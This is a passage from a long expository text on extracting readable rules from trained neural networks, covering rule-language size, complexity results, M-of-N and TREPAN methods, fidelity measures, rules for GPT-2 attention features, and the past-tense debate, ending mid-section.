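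C(10, 5) = 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

To see why nothing shorter works, suppose only conditions 1 to 5 hold. Some conjunction must cover this case. If it left out condition 1, it would also cover the case in which only conditions 2 to 5 hold, where the answer should be no. The same is true of the other four conditions, so the conjunction must require all five. Every other choice of five conditions needs its own conjunction for the same reason, since one shared by two choices would require at least six conditions and miss both cases.

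For "at least 10 of 20", the number of conjunctions rises to 184,756. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 13 working weeks.

Parity, or whether an odd number of conditions hold, is harder still for DNF. Changing any one condition changes the answer, so a conjunction that left out a condition would cover both yes and no cases. Each conjunction must therefore mention all n conditions and can cover only one case. Half of the 2^n cases have an odd number of true conditions, so DNF needs 2^(n−1) conjunctions, which is 512 for ten conditions and 524,288 for twenty.

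A network with ten hidden units can compute the parity of ten conditions. The first unit responds when at least one condition holds, the second when at least two hold, and so on up to ten. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their responses, which gives 1 when an odd number of conditions hold and 0 when an even number do.

The table compares the size of these functions in several languages. The merged diagram is a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, so it only has to track a running count.

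| Language | At least 5 of 10 | At least 10 of 20 | Odd number of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the form "at least M of N" or "exactly M of N" | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conjunctions in the shortest DNF | 252 | 184,756 | 512 |
| Leaves in the smallest decision tree | 462 | 352,716 | 1,024 |
| Tests in a merged diagram | 30 | 110 | 19 |

Whether a unit has short rules depends on the language used to write them. The 10-of-20 unit has no short rules in DNF, but it takes only one line if counting is allowed. The second MONK's problem, where exactly two of six features must have their first value, is a smaller example. It takes 15 conjunctions of six conditions each in DNF, but only one rule that allows counting.

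Counting rules are not always shorter. The rule "A and B, or C and D" takes two conjunctions in DNF, but no single threshold unit can compute it, for the same reason that none could fit the altered bean table.

The choice of language also affects how hard the rules are to find. Alexander and Mozer described symbolic expressions as "weight templates", patterns that a unit's weights would follow if it computed a given expression. By choosing suitable expressions, they could efficiently find the template that best matched the unit's actual weights.

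Choosing a better language cannot give most functions a short description. There are 2^1024 functions of ten binary inputs but fewer than 2^1000 descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so in any language fixed in advance, fewer than one function in 16 million has a description that short. Trained networks are not random samples from these functions, so many of them may have short descriptions, but nobody can assume that they do.

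Any function can be described in one word if the word is invented after seeing the function. Adding "odd" to a rule language is acceptable because people already know what it means, but a pathologist would learn nothing from a word that stood for the outputs of one soybean network.

### Short rules that are hard to find

Even when a short rule set exists, finding it may take too long. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nearly all researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time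 algorithm, an assumption written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

The standard NP-complete problem, satisfiability (SAT), is to decide whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be made true. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn any such formula into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time. If the formula can never be true, the network always answers no, and its shortest rule set is the single word "never". A program that quickly found the shortest rule set for every network would therefore also solve SAT quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

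Here a short rule exists but is hard to find. The 10-of-20 unit is the opposite case, since it has no short DNF but a simple program can write out the long one without any search.

Checking a proposed rule can be just as hard. Wurm builds a network from a formula made of clauses, each of which can be satisfied in three ways. Each clause gets a unit that can reach 1 only if the clause is satisfied, and the output reaches 1 only if all the clause units do. The rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" is then true exactly when the formula has no solution. Wurm proves that checking propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A single counterexample quickly shows that a rule is false, but if NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers believe, some true rules have no short proof.

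The best-known early result on rule extraction itself comes from a 1996 workshop paper by Golea. As Zhou reports it, extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from the data. Rule learners cope by accepting a good answer instead of the best one. ID3, for example, never goes back to check whether another choice of feature would have led to a smaller tree. NP-hardness therefore doesn't prove that networks have no extractable rules, since the same argument would prove that rule learners cannot learn any.

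Barceló and colleagues compared kinds of model by the computational complexity of answering certain questions about their decisions. Suppose a model diagnoses blight when at least two of three signs (spots, a wet month and mould) are present, and a plant has the first two but no mould.

- What is the smallest change that would alter the diagnosis? Removing one sign is enough.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the diagnosis? Spots and a wet month do, whatever the value for mould. The paper calls this a minimum sufficient reason.
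- If only the spots are known, how many of the possible plants would get the diagnosis? Three out of four would.

They also considered how to check whether a given set of facts is sufficient. The table shows how hard the questions are in general for three kinds of model, all with binary features. "Decision diagrams" are diagrams whose branches can merge and which test each feature at most once on any path. Ordinary decision trees are a special case.

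| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Networks with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Counting | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

#P is the counting counterpart of NP. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would, on standard assumptions, remain hard even for a program that got instant answers to NP problems.

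On those assumptions, all four questions are harder to answer for networks with hidden layers than for decision diagrams, which agrees with the common view that trees are more interpretable. But whether a perceptron is easier to analyse than a tree depends on the question. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, while for a perceptron it is enough to rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and take them from the top. The counting question is easier for trees. Barceló and colleagues accept that their ranking depends on the questions chosen, and they do not present complexity as the definitive measure of interpretability.

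With a further assumption from a finer-grained theory, they also found that, for a restricted class of networks, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

All these questions are about single decisions, whereas a rule set describes the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends the approach to questions about a model's overall behaviour, again for decision trees, linear models and neural networks.

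Recent work has moved from rules to circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce some of its behaviour by themselves. Many researchers hope to understand large networks by finding small circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete if the circuit only has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every possible input. Finding such circuits remains hard even when the network is shallow or when a circuit close to the smallest size would be enough.

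*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of how a search can go wrong. A toy network has two binary inputs, x and y, and six components. Component 1 copies y, components 2 and 3 copy x, components 4 and 5 each output 1 when x and y differ, and component 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components output 1. The two pairs cancel out, so the network's output is y, and component 1 alone would be enough.

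A natural method deletes one component at a time and keeps each deletion that leaves all the answers unchanged. In this network, it deletes component 6 and then stops, because removing any of the remaining five changes some answers. To go further, it would have to delete a matching pair together. Checking pairs is still manageable, but a large network has an enormous number of possible groups.

### Why hardness in the worst case leaves a particular network open

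These theorems show that, under the stated assumptions, no polynomial-time method works for every network, but they don't identify which networks are difficult. The proofs use networks built to encode SAT or some other hard problem, and a network trained on soybean data may have nothing in common with them. The bean perceptron belongs to the same broad class of models, yet its rule is easy to write out.

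Size also matters, because the complexity results describe what happens as networks grow without limit and set no minimum time for any particular network. A computer can list a network's output for all 432 possible MONK's robots almost instantly. Even 20 binary inputs give only about a million cases, which are still quick to list.

Such results can be far from practice. The exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, was that the time needed to solve SAT with three-part clauses must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough to benefit. A theorem that a problem is easier than people thought can make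 no difference to any case they will ever meet, and the same caution applies to theorems about hardness.

The refutation does not overturn the results on rules and circuits, because they depend on P ≠ NP and related assumptions. Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new method does not extend to NP problems in general.

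Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic about trained networks. They accept that such networks might have an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing methods often return circuits that contain unnecessary parts, or that match the network on a test set but fail elsewhere. These failures are better evidence about real networks than the theorems are, because they were observed in real networks. But they are evidence about particular search methods, and another method might do better.

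The same paper identifies an easier task. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a circuit that reproduces a network's answer on a given input, and one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit. The circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. The paper suggests that popular methods sometimes give interesting results because they are in effect solving this easier problem.

Hadad and colleagues obtained guaranteed answers for particular networks, although the general problem is intractable. They used a verification program, which proves statements about all the inputs in a region, on vision networks that are standard test cases in that field. The circuits they found provably stay within a set tolerance of the network's output throughout a region around chosen images. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching after tiny changes to an image. The guarantees cover only the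 chosen regions, and a circuit is a smaller network that somebody would still have to translate into rules.

Rule extraction has mostly been tried on small networks. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, found that most of the methods it covered were for networks with no more than three hidden layers, and that extraction can need a lot of computation for larger ones. Anyone who says that rules can't be extracted from a particular large network should be able to say which methods failed on it, what rule language they used and how long they ran.

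### Rules that nobody can use

Rules can be easy to find and still not be useful. A short program can print all 184,756 conjunctions for "at least 10 of 20" in seconds. Each line is easy to read, and a person could apply them by hand in a few months, but hardly anyone would work out from the printout that the rule is to count to ten. The disguised SAT network has the opposite problem, because anyone could use its rule, "never", but perhaps nobody can find it.

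Rule learners can have this problem too. Mooney's long DNF rule sets for the meanings of "line" came straight from a rule learner. Rules extracted from networks also often repeat one another. The 2023 review calls pruning extracted rules an essential step that the literature often underemphasizes.

Explicit rules can also be hard to reason about. Applying a DNF rule set to one plant is simple, because the reader only has to look for a conjunction that fits. But deciding whether a DNF rule set covers every possible case is co-NP-complete in general, so a pathologist checking the rules for gaps could face the same kind of search as someone checking a rule against a network.

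What counts as usable depends on the reader and the purpose. A farmer may need one diagnosis, while an engineer may need to change a rule without breaking the others. Researchers have usually avoided this complication by measuring the rules themselves. According to Zhou, the prevailing measure of comprehensibility is the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. By that measure, "at least 10 of 20" becomes more comprehensible when the language allows counting, because one rule replaces 184,756. This measure doesn't involve readers, so finding out whether people understand shorter rules better requires trials with them.

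## Recovering rules from a trained network

Decompositional methods recover rules from a trained network by turning each hidden and output unit into a rule and then chaining the rules together. Pedagogical methods use the network only as an oracle, giving it inputs and training a readable model on its outputs. Some methods combine the two approaches, examining units but writing rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

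### Reading rules off one unit

Suppose a unit has four yes-or-no inputs, A, B, C and D, with weights of 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 0.2, and a threshold of 7.

A subset search first tries each input alone, and none exceeds the threshold. Then it tries pairs. A and B give 8.0, A and C give 8.1, and B and C give 7.9, while any pair with D in it falls well short. Every larger set that passes contains one of those three pairs, so the search discards it as redundant. Three rules remain:

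- If A and B, the unit is active.
- If A and C, the unit is active.
- If B and C, the unit is active.

The M-of-N method first groups A, B and C, which are practically interchangeable, and gives each a weight of 4.0. It then drops D, because D's weight of 0.2 is too small to reach the threshold with only one of those inputs on, and is unnecessary with two. This leaves a single rule, which is that the unit is active if at least two of A, B and C are on. Both descriptions match the unit on all 16 combinations of inputs.

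The choice hardly matters with four inputs, but a unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets to search, and the number of conjunctions can become very large, as it did for "at least 10 of 20". Programmers therefore limit the search. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that an early team, Saito and Nakano, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

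### The M-of-N algorithm step by step

Towell and Shavlik's algorithm applies the idea of interchangeable inputs to a whole network. Their earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the example of a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. The weights on inputs A, C and F are close to 6.1, and the other four are close to 1.1.

1. **Group the links.** The program keeps joining the links with the most similar weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. Here it ends with two groups.
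2. **Average each group.** Every link in a group gets the group's average weight, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. **Eliminate groups that make no difference.** The four weak links can add at most 4.4. One strong link and all the weak ones make 10.5, which is too little, and two strong links make 12.2 by themselves. The weak links can never change the outcome, so they go. When arithmetic alone does not settle the matter, the program runs through the training examples and removes any group that none of them needs.
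4. **Readjust the thresholds.** The changes so far may have altered when units respond. The program freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds, using a steeper response curve so that the units behave more like switches.
5. **Write each unit as a weighted rule.** This one is active if 6.1 times the number of A, C and F that are on exceeds 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** The weighted rule becomes "at least two of A, C and F".

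The last step can produce more than one rule for a unit. Suppose four conditions are worth 5.1 each, three others are worth 3.5 each, and the total must exceed 10. The unit then needs three rules: two of the four, or one of the four and two of the three, or all of the three. If a unit would need more than five rules, the program leaves it as a weighted sum.

Grouping makes the work manageable because the time for the M-of-N method grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit, whereas the time for subset search grows exponentially with that number.

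The method assumes that units are almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training has not changed what each unit represents. The second assumption makes sense only if the hidden units represented something before training, so Towell and Shavlik built their networks from rules.

### Finding promoters in DNA

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where a protein, RNA polymerase, binds to start reading a gene. The task was to decide whether a sequence of 57 nucleotides, each A, G, T or C, contained a promoter. Half of the 106 examples did.

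In 1990 Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier compared several methods by leaving out one of the 106 examples at a time and training on the other 105. An ordinary backpropagation network got 8 wrong (92% accuracy), and ID3 got 19 wrong (82%). The gap gave anyone who wanted accurate, readable rules for promoters a good reason to try to extract them from a network.

The team's own system, KBANN, made only 4 errors. It began with 14 rules that Noordewier had compiled from the biological literature. According to these rules, a promoter needs a suitable twist in the DNA (the conformation) and two binding sites, about 35 and 10 nucleotides before the start of the gene. Each site must contain one of four listed sequences, such as TATAAT. KBANN turned the rules into units that worked as AND and OR gates. It then added very weak links to the remaining inputs, so that training could bring in nucleotides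 the rules had left out. Finally, it trained the network with ordinary backpropagation. The hidden units therefore had names such as "minus-10 site" before training began.

Without training, the biological rules classified sequences no better than chance. None of the 106 sequences satisfied them, so they classified every one as negative and scored 50%.

For the 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik divided the examples into ten parts, used each part once as the test set, and repeated the procedure ten times. The M-of-N rules did not differ significantly in accuracy from the networks they came from. These rules were significantly more accurate than those from subset search, from C4.5 (Quinlan's successor to ID3), and from two other programs that were also given the biological rules. On a second DNA task, finding the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene, C4.5 did as well as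 the networks and the M-of-N rules, and only the subset rules were clearly worse.

The rule sets from the two extraction methods differed most in length. On promoters, subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The M-of-N method produced nine rules from a network with about 3,000 links. One of the nine recognises the minus-10 site if at least two of three positions hold their specified nucleotides (C, A and T respectively) and none holds a nucleotide from a list of forbidden alternatives.

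That rule is fairly easy to apply, but five of the eight rules for binding sites remained weighted sums. One of these counts how many nucleotides match each of three patterns, multiplies the counts by 4.0, 1.5 and −1.5, adds the results, and checks whether the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky" but pointed out that molecular biologists already used similar tables of weights. A person can work through such a rule by hand, but it is still a small perceptron, and understanding it takes the same sort of effort as understanding the bean perceptron.

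In the team's earlier tests, the extracted rules were more accurate than the networks. The team attributed this to overfitting. In their view, the networks had used many weak links to fit accidental details of the training examples, and extraction removed those links. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved and the rules stayed about the same, so the rules' advantage disappeared.

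### How much the biological rules helped

A simple experiment in Ortega's *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* gives reason to read the promoter results differently. Without using a learning program, Ortega dropped the conformation rules, which had weak biological support and which earlier programs had also discarded, and then allowed some mismatches in each of the listed sequences.

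| Mismatches allowed per sequence | Correct out of 106 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 53.8% |
| One | 78 | 73.6% |
| Two | 99 | 93.4% |
| Three | 90 | 84.9% |
| Four | 62 | 58.5% |

The 93.4% is not a fair test score, because setting the number of mismatches at two required looking at all the examples. But a program that chose the number from only 10 training examples averaged 88.7% on new examples, and 92.5% when it had 85 training examples.

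The biological rules were already nearly right. They listed suitable nucleotides but required all of them, when most would have been enough. Much of what the network learned, and the M-of-N method then extracted, was this correction. The correction was worth knowing, and the program found it without anyone suggesting it, but finding it was a much smaller achievement than discovering the structure of a promoter from 106 sequences.

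The ordinary network, which had no biological rules, got 98 of the 106 sequences right, against 102 for KBANN. A difference of four sequences is weak evidence that the prior rules improved accuracy. The prior rules did more for readability, because they gave the hidden units meanings that the extracted rules could use. Towell and Shavlik said that networks starting from random weights violate their method's assumptions, so the method did not cover the ordinary network, which was the one compared with ID3.

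They also tested faulty starting rules on the first two MONK's problems, deleting, adding or swapping conditions in the correct rules before building each network. Whenever a network learned problem 2, the M-of-N method recovered the correct rule from it exactly. But with 7 of the 15 faulty rule sets for that problem, the network could not fit even its training examples. An ordinary network with no prior rules could learn the problem reliably from 47% of the robots, so in those seven cases starting with faulty rules was worse than starting with none.

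### Training a tree on the network's answers

Pedagogical methods avoid these assumptions because they do not analyze the hidden units. The best known is TREPAN, which grows a decision tree that imitates a network. Craven and Shavlik presented it in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as it grows. Each test divides the examples, so a test near the bottom may depend on a handful of cases. TREPAN can make up new cases and ask the network to classify them. At every branching point it collects at least 1,000 cases before choosing a test. It works as follows:

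1. The network labels all the training examples. These labels replace the true ones, so the tree learns the network's mistakes along with everything else.
2. TREPAN picks the part of the tree with the most room for improvement. For each unfinished branch it multiplies the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree disagrees with the network. A branch with 20% of the cases and 10% disagreement scores 0.02, and comes before one with 5% of the cases and 30% disagreement, which scores 0.015.
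3. If the branch has too few examples, TREPAN invents more. It draws a random value for each feature, in line with how often the value occurs in the training data, and keeps only cases that satisfy all the tests leading to that branch.
4. It finds the best test on a single feature and then tries to extend it to an M-of-N test by adding conditions one at a time.
5. It stops dividing a branch when it is confident that the network gives nearly all cases there the same answer. The whole tree stops at a set size, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

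Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four data sets. In the table, fidelity is the share of test examples on which the tree and the network gave the same answer.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (468 examples) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
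| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees TREPAN extracted from trained networks were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the same data. The difference was almost 11 points on heart disease and was significant on every dataset except promoters. TREPAN's trees also had fewer tests, though this count slightly understates their complexity, since one M-of-N test can list several conditions.

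Inventing cases also has a drawback. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in nature. The network will classify these cases anyway, and the tree may use some of its 15 tests to imitate those classifications.

TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any opaque model. Researchers now call this approach training a surrogate model, a readable model that stands in for one that is hard to read.

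### Automata from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a set of internal values from each step to the next. The natural readable form of such a network is often a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table showing which state follows which. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s needs only two states, "odd" and "even", and switches between them at every 1.

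A common way to extract an automaton is to run the network on many strings, group similar internal values, treat each group as a state, and record how the symbols move the network between groups. Baron's survey *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* already included automaton extraction, as a more specialised technique for networks that recognise formal languages. Later methods corrected a proposed automaton by querying the network and using strings on which the automaton failed.

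An exact automaton is possible only when the task needs limited memory. To check that every opening bracket in a string has a closing one, a machine must keep count of the open brackets, and no fixed number of states is enough for every depth of nesting.

### Four ways to judge extracted rules

By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need a common standard. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for the quality of extracted rules, which Zhou defines in this way:

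- **Accuracy:** how often the rules classify new examples correctly.
- **Fidelity:** how often the rules give the same answer as the network.
- **Consistency:** whether rules from separate training sessions classify new examples in the same way.
- **Comprehensibility:** how many rules there are and how many conditions each one has.

The two bean perceptrons show why consistency needs its own place on the list. Two rule sets, each matching its own perceptron perfectly, still disagree about the new plant. If a network is arbitrary, rules that match it perfectly are arbitrary too. A pathologist who saw only one of the two rule sets could easily mistake it for a discovery about blight.

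Zhou pointed out that accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the network is wrong, because rules that give the correct answer then disagree with the network. Rules that are more accurate than their network, as in Towell and Shavlik's early tests, can reach 100% fidelity only by becoming less accurate.

### Do rules with 95% fidelity describe the network?

The usual objection to surrogate models is that a rule set that disagrees with the network on one case in twenty is a different model. Studying the rules explains how that model works, but does not establish that the network works the same way.

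The 95% fidelity partly reflects the accuracy of both models, since two accurate models must agree on most cases even if they have nothing else in common. If a network is 95% accurate, rules with 95% fidelity could in principle agree with it on every correct answer and none of its mistakes. Those rules would not explain the mistakes, which are often the reason people want an explanation.

Published results suggest that this happens to some extent. Towell and Shavlik reported that their promoter rules agreed with the networks on 98% of the training examples the networks classified correctly, but on only 10% of those the networks misclassified. On the splice-junction task, the figures were 95% and 31%.

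A similar calculation is possible for TREPAN. When there are only two classes and the models disagree, exactly one of them is right. On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the examples, and the network was 3 percentage points more accurate, so the tree alone was right on about 5.7% of the examples and the network alone on about 8.7%. Since the network was wrong on 9.4%, the tree reproduced only about 40% of its mistakes. The same calculation gives 90% for the heart disease data, so the problem does not occur on every dataset.

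Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, measured fidelity on a network's mistakes directly. They trained a small network to judge whether cars were acceptable, then fitted a tree to its answers with a simplified version of TREPAN that generated no extra cases. The tree had 95.1% fidelity overall but only 38.5% on the network's mistakes. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 346 cars, on which the network made 13 mistakes. The tree repeated 5 of them, corrected 8 and made 9 of its own, so both models were about 96% accurate. Thirteen mistakes are a small sample, but an engineer using this tree to explain them would have been misled about most of them.

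Zhou answers the objection by distinguishing two uses for the rules. If the network is only a tool for producing a good set of rules, which will then make the decisions, fidelity is irrelevant. For example, if TREPAN's heart-disease tree is 81.8% accurate and a hospital uses the tree, it doesn't matter what the network would have predicted. But if the aim is to understand the network, fidelity is essential and accuracy is irrelevant, because rules that correct the network's mistakes hide how it works. Zhou thought that researchers had confused these aims by asking for fidelity and accuracy at once.

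This answers the objection for people who discard the network, but not for someone whose loan application a network has rejected and who receives an explanation from a tree. The remaining replies are attempts to raise the tree's fidelity to the network.

Lal and Mithal's own method, NN2Rules, raises it to 100%. It is a decompositional method for networks of ReLU units. The program finds which combinations of feature values activate each unit in the first layer, keeps the weighted sum for each combination, and carries both forward to the next layer. In the paper's example, a small network classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe from their colour and size. The program reduces this network to two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium-sized, or red and big.

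Exact rules for real data are much longer. The networks in the experiments had only nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next. The exact lists contain a rule for every way of getting a positive answer. Lal and Mithal also tested shorter lists, keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Data set | Rules in exact list | Rules in shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Its fidelity on the network's mistakes |
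|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On nursery admissions, dropping 38 of the 280 rules hardly changed overall fidelity, but the shorter list no longer reproduced almost half of the network's mistakes. The deleted rules covered combinations absent from the training data, where a network is most likely to go wrong. Lal and Mithal conclude that people can safely prune the lists to make them easier to understand. Their figures support this for income and contraception, but not for the other two data sets if the purpose is to study errors.

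Another approach is to require that each rule be certain, even if the rules don't cover every case. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun described a way to prove that a rule holds for a network. The program assumes that the rule's conditions are met but the network gives the opposite answer, then works out the range of values each unit could have. If some unit has no possible value, the assumption was false and the rule is proved. For the four-input unit, one such rule is "if A and B, the unit is active". When A and B are on, the total is at least 8.0, but the total for an inactive unit is at most 7, so the rule holds.

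Thrun tried this on a network that modelled a robot arm, where some joint positions would make the arm hit the table. One proved rule used limits on just two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all positions, but few rules were that broad. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the positions on average, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions was curved, and near it each rule covered only a tiny region. Thrun wrote that neural networks "are their own best description" and doubted that compact, accurate rules would ever be available for arbitrary networks.

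Extracted rules can therefore be short, cover every input, or match the network exactly, but for many networks they cannot do all three at once. When a paper reports a single fidelity figure, it helps to know how long the rules are and how well they match the network on inputs the network gets wrong.

### Rules for parts of a language model

Nearly all of this work used small networks with a fixed list of input features. Modern language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the meaning of a token depends on what came before it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to extract rules from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

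An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It scores each earlier token, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' contributions in those proportions. The result is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. To break it into more manageable pieces, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on each head. This second network rewrites the head's output as a combination of a few "features" from a set of 2,048.

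Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues considered this subjective and often incomplete. They worked from the model's weights instead, in the same spirit as the decompositional methods of the 1990s, and looked for three kinds of rule:

- A **skip-gram rule** activates a feature when one token appears somewhere before another. One feature in the first layer responds to "then" when "If" has come earlier.
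- An **absence rule** suppresses a feature that would otherwise be active. Another feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- A **counting rule** depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to respond more strongly when the word "games" appears several times.

Absence rules arise because tokens compete for attention. The token "://" adds 0.119 to the web-address feature when it receives all the attention, while "twitter" adds −0.007. But "twitter" has the higher attention score, so it draws attention away from "://". If the two split the attention equally, the total falls from 0.119 to 0.056. No part of the head needs to represent "this is not a Twitter address". Someone reading only the texts that activate the feature would probably miss the exception, because those texts wouldn't include Twitter addresses.

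The 24,576 possible input features form about 604 million pairs, each a candidate rule. For each output feature, the team kept the 100 earlier-token features that promoted it most, matched each with 100 features of the current token, and ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs.

They found that about 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of the features well. The rules worked best in the early layers, while features in later layers needed more rules and still matched less closely. The paper reports absence rules for over a fourth of first-layer features in one place and over a third in another, and for a majority of features across the whole model. When the team inserted the distracting word into texts that activated a feature, the activation fell, and each extra copy lowered it further.

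The standard for "described well" was fairly lenient. A rule only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from randomly chosen texts that did not activate it at all. Random texts rarely contain a near miss, such as a Twitter address, so a rule without the necessary exception could still score highly. The team acknowledged that their test favours rules that are too broad. The fidelity figures had a similar weakness, since they looked good overall but were poor on the network's mistakes.

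Length is again a problem. With 100 rules per feature and 2,048 features in each of 144 heads, a full description of the attention layers would take about 29 million rules, for a model with about 124 million weights. Each rule is easy to read, but many refer to features that someone would still have to interpret. The description would also leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers.

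None of these figures measures how much of the model's behaviour the rules account for. The team did not replace the attention heads with rules and check whether GPT-2 still predicted the same next words, which would be the closest equivalent of TREPAN's fidelity test.

Research on circuits comes closer to explaining whole answers, but usually for one prompt at a time. Researchers trace how features in one layer activate features in the next until the model produces a word. Friedman and colleagues point out that most of these methods take the pattern of attention as given, so they do not explain why the model attended to one token and not another. Anthropic researchers who traced circuits in one of the company's Claude models in 2025 said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected the prompts and judged success themselves, and the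 figure does not mean they had explained a quarter of the model.

The circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified in 2026 have guarantees, but these are only local and apply to vision networks far smaller than current language models. Methods without such guarantees are more open to Adolfi and colleagues' criticism that circuits often fail beyond the test set. Researchers can now give readable accounts of many individual parts of large language models and of some individual answers, but they cannot yet produce a rule set with known fidelity to a whole model.

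## When the absence of rules was the claim: the English past tense

Engineers who wanted rules from a network saw their absence as a shortcoming, but some psychologists made it their main claim. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that learned to turn "walk" into "walked" without storing a rule, and suggested that people might do the same. Over the following decade, supporters and critics built rival programs and compared their accuracy on new verbs. Accuracy could settle only part of the argument, because a program can get every verb right without working as a speaker does.

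### A network offered as evidence about the mind

In speech, most English verbs form the past tense by adding "id" after a t or d sound (extended), "t" after other unvoiced consonants (talked) and "d" after everything else (solved).

Children's mistakes had persuaded many linguists that children learn the past tense as a rule. At first a child correctly uses a handful of past tenses, mostly irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Later the child says "comed" or "goed", which no adult has taught them. Children who learn an invented verb, "rick", will also say that a man "ricked" yesterday. The correct irregular forms return over several years.

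Rumelhart and McClelland argued that behaviour can fit a rule that is not stored anywhere in the system. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but results from the forces that balls of wax exert on each other under pressure. The wax contains no copy of the rule. They opposed what they called the "explicit inaccessible rule" view, which holds that the brain stores the rules of grammar as statements and consults them, although speakers cannot put them into words. They accepted that rules describe language well and denied only that speakers must store them.

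They used a miniature network to show how this could work. It had eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern switched on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output kept the first two and replaced 7 with 8 or 8 with 7, so 2-4-7 became 2-4-8. They made one of the 18 possible patterns an exception, so 1-4-7 stayed as it was.

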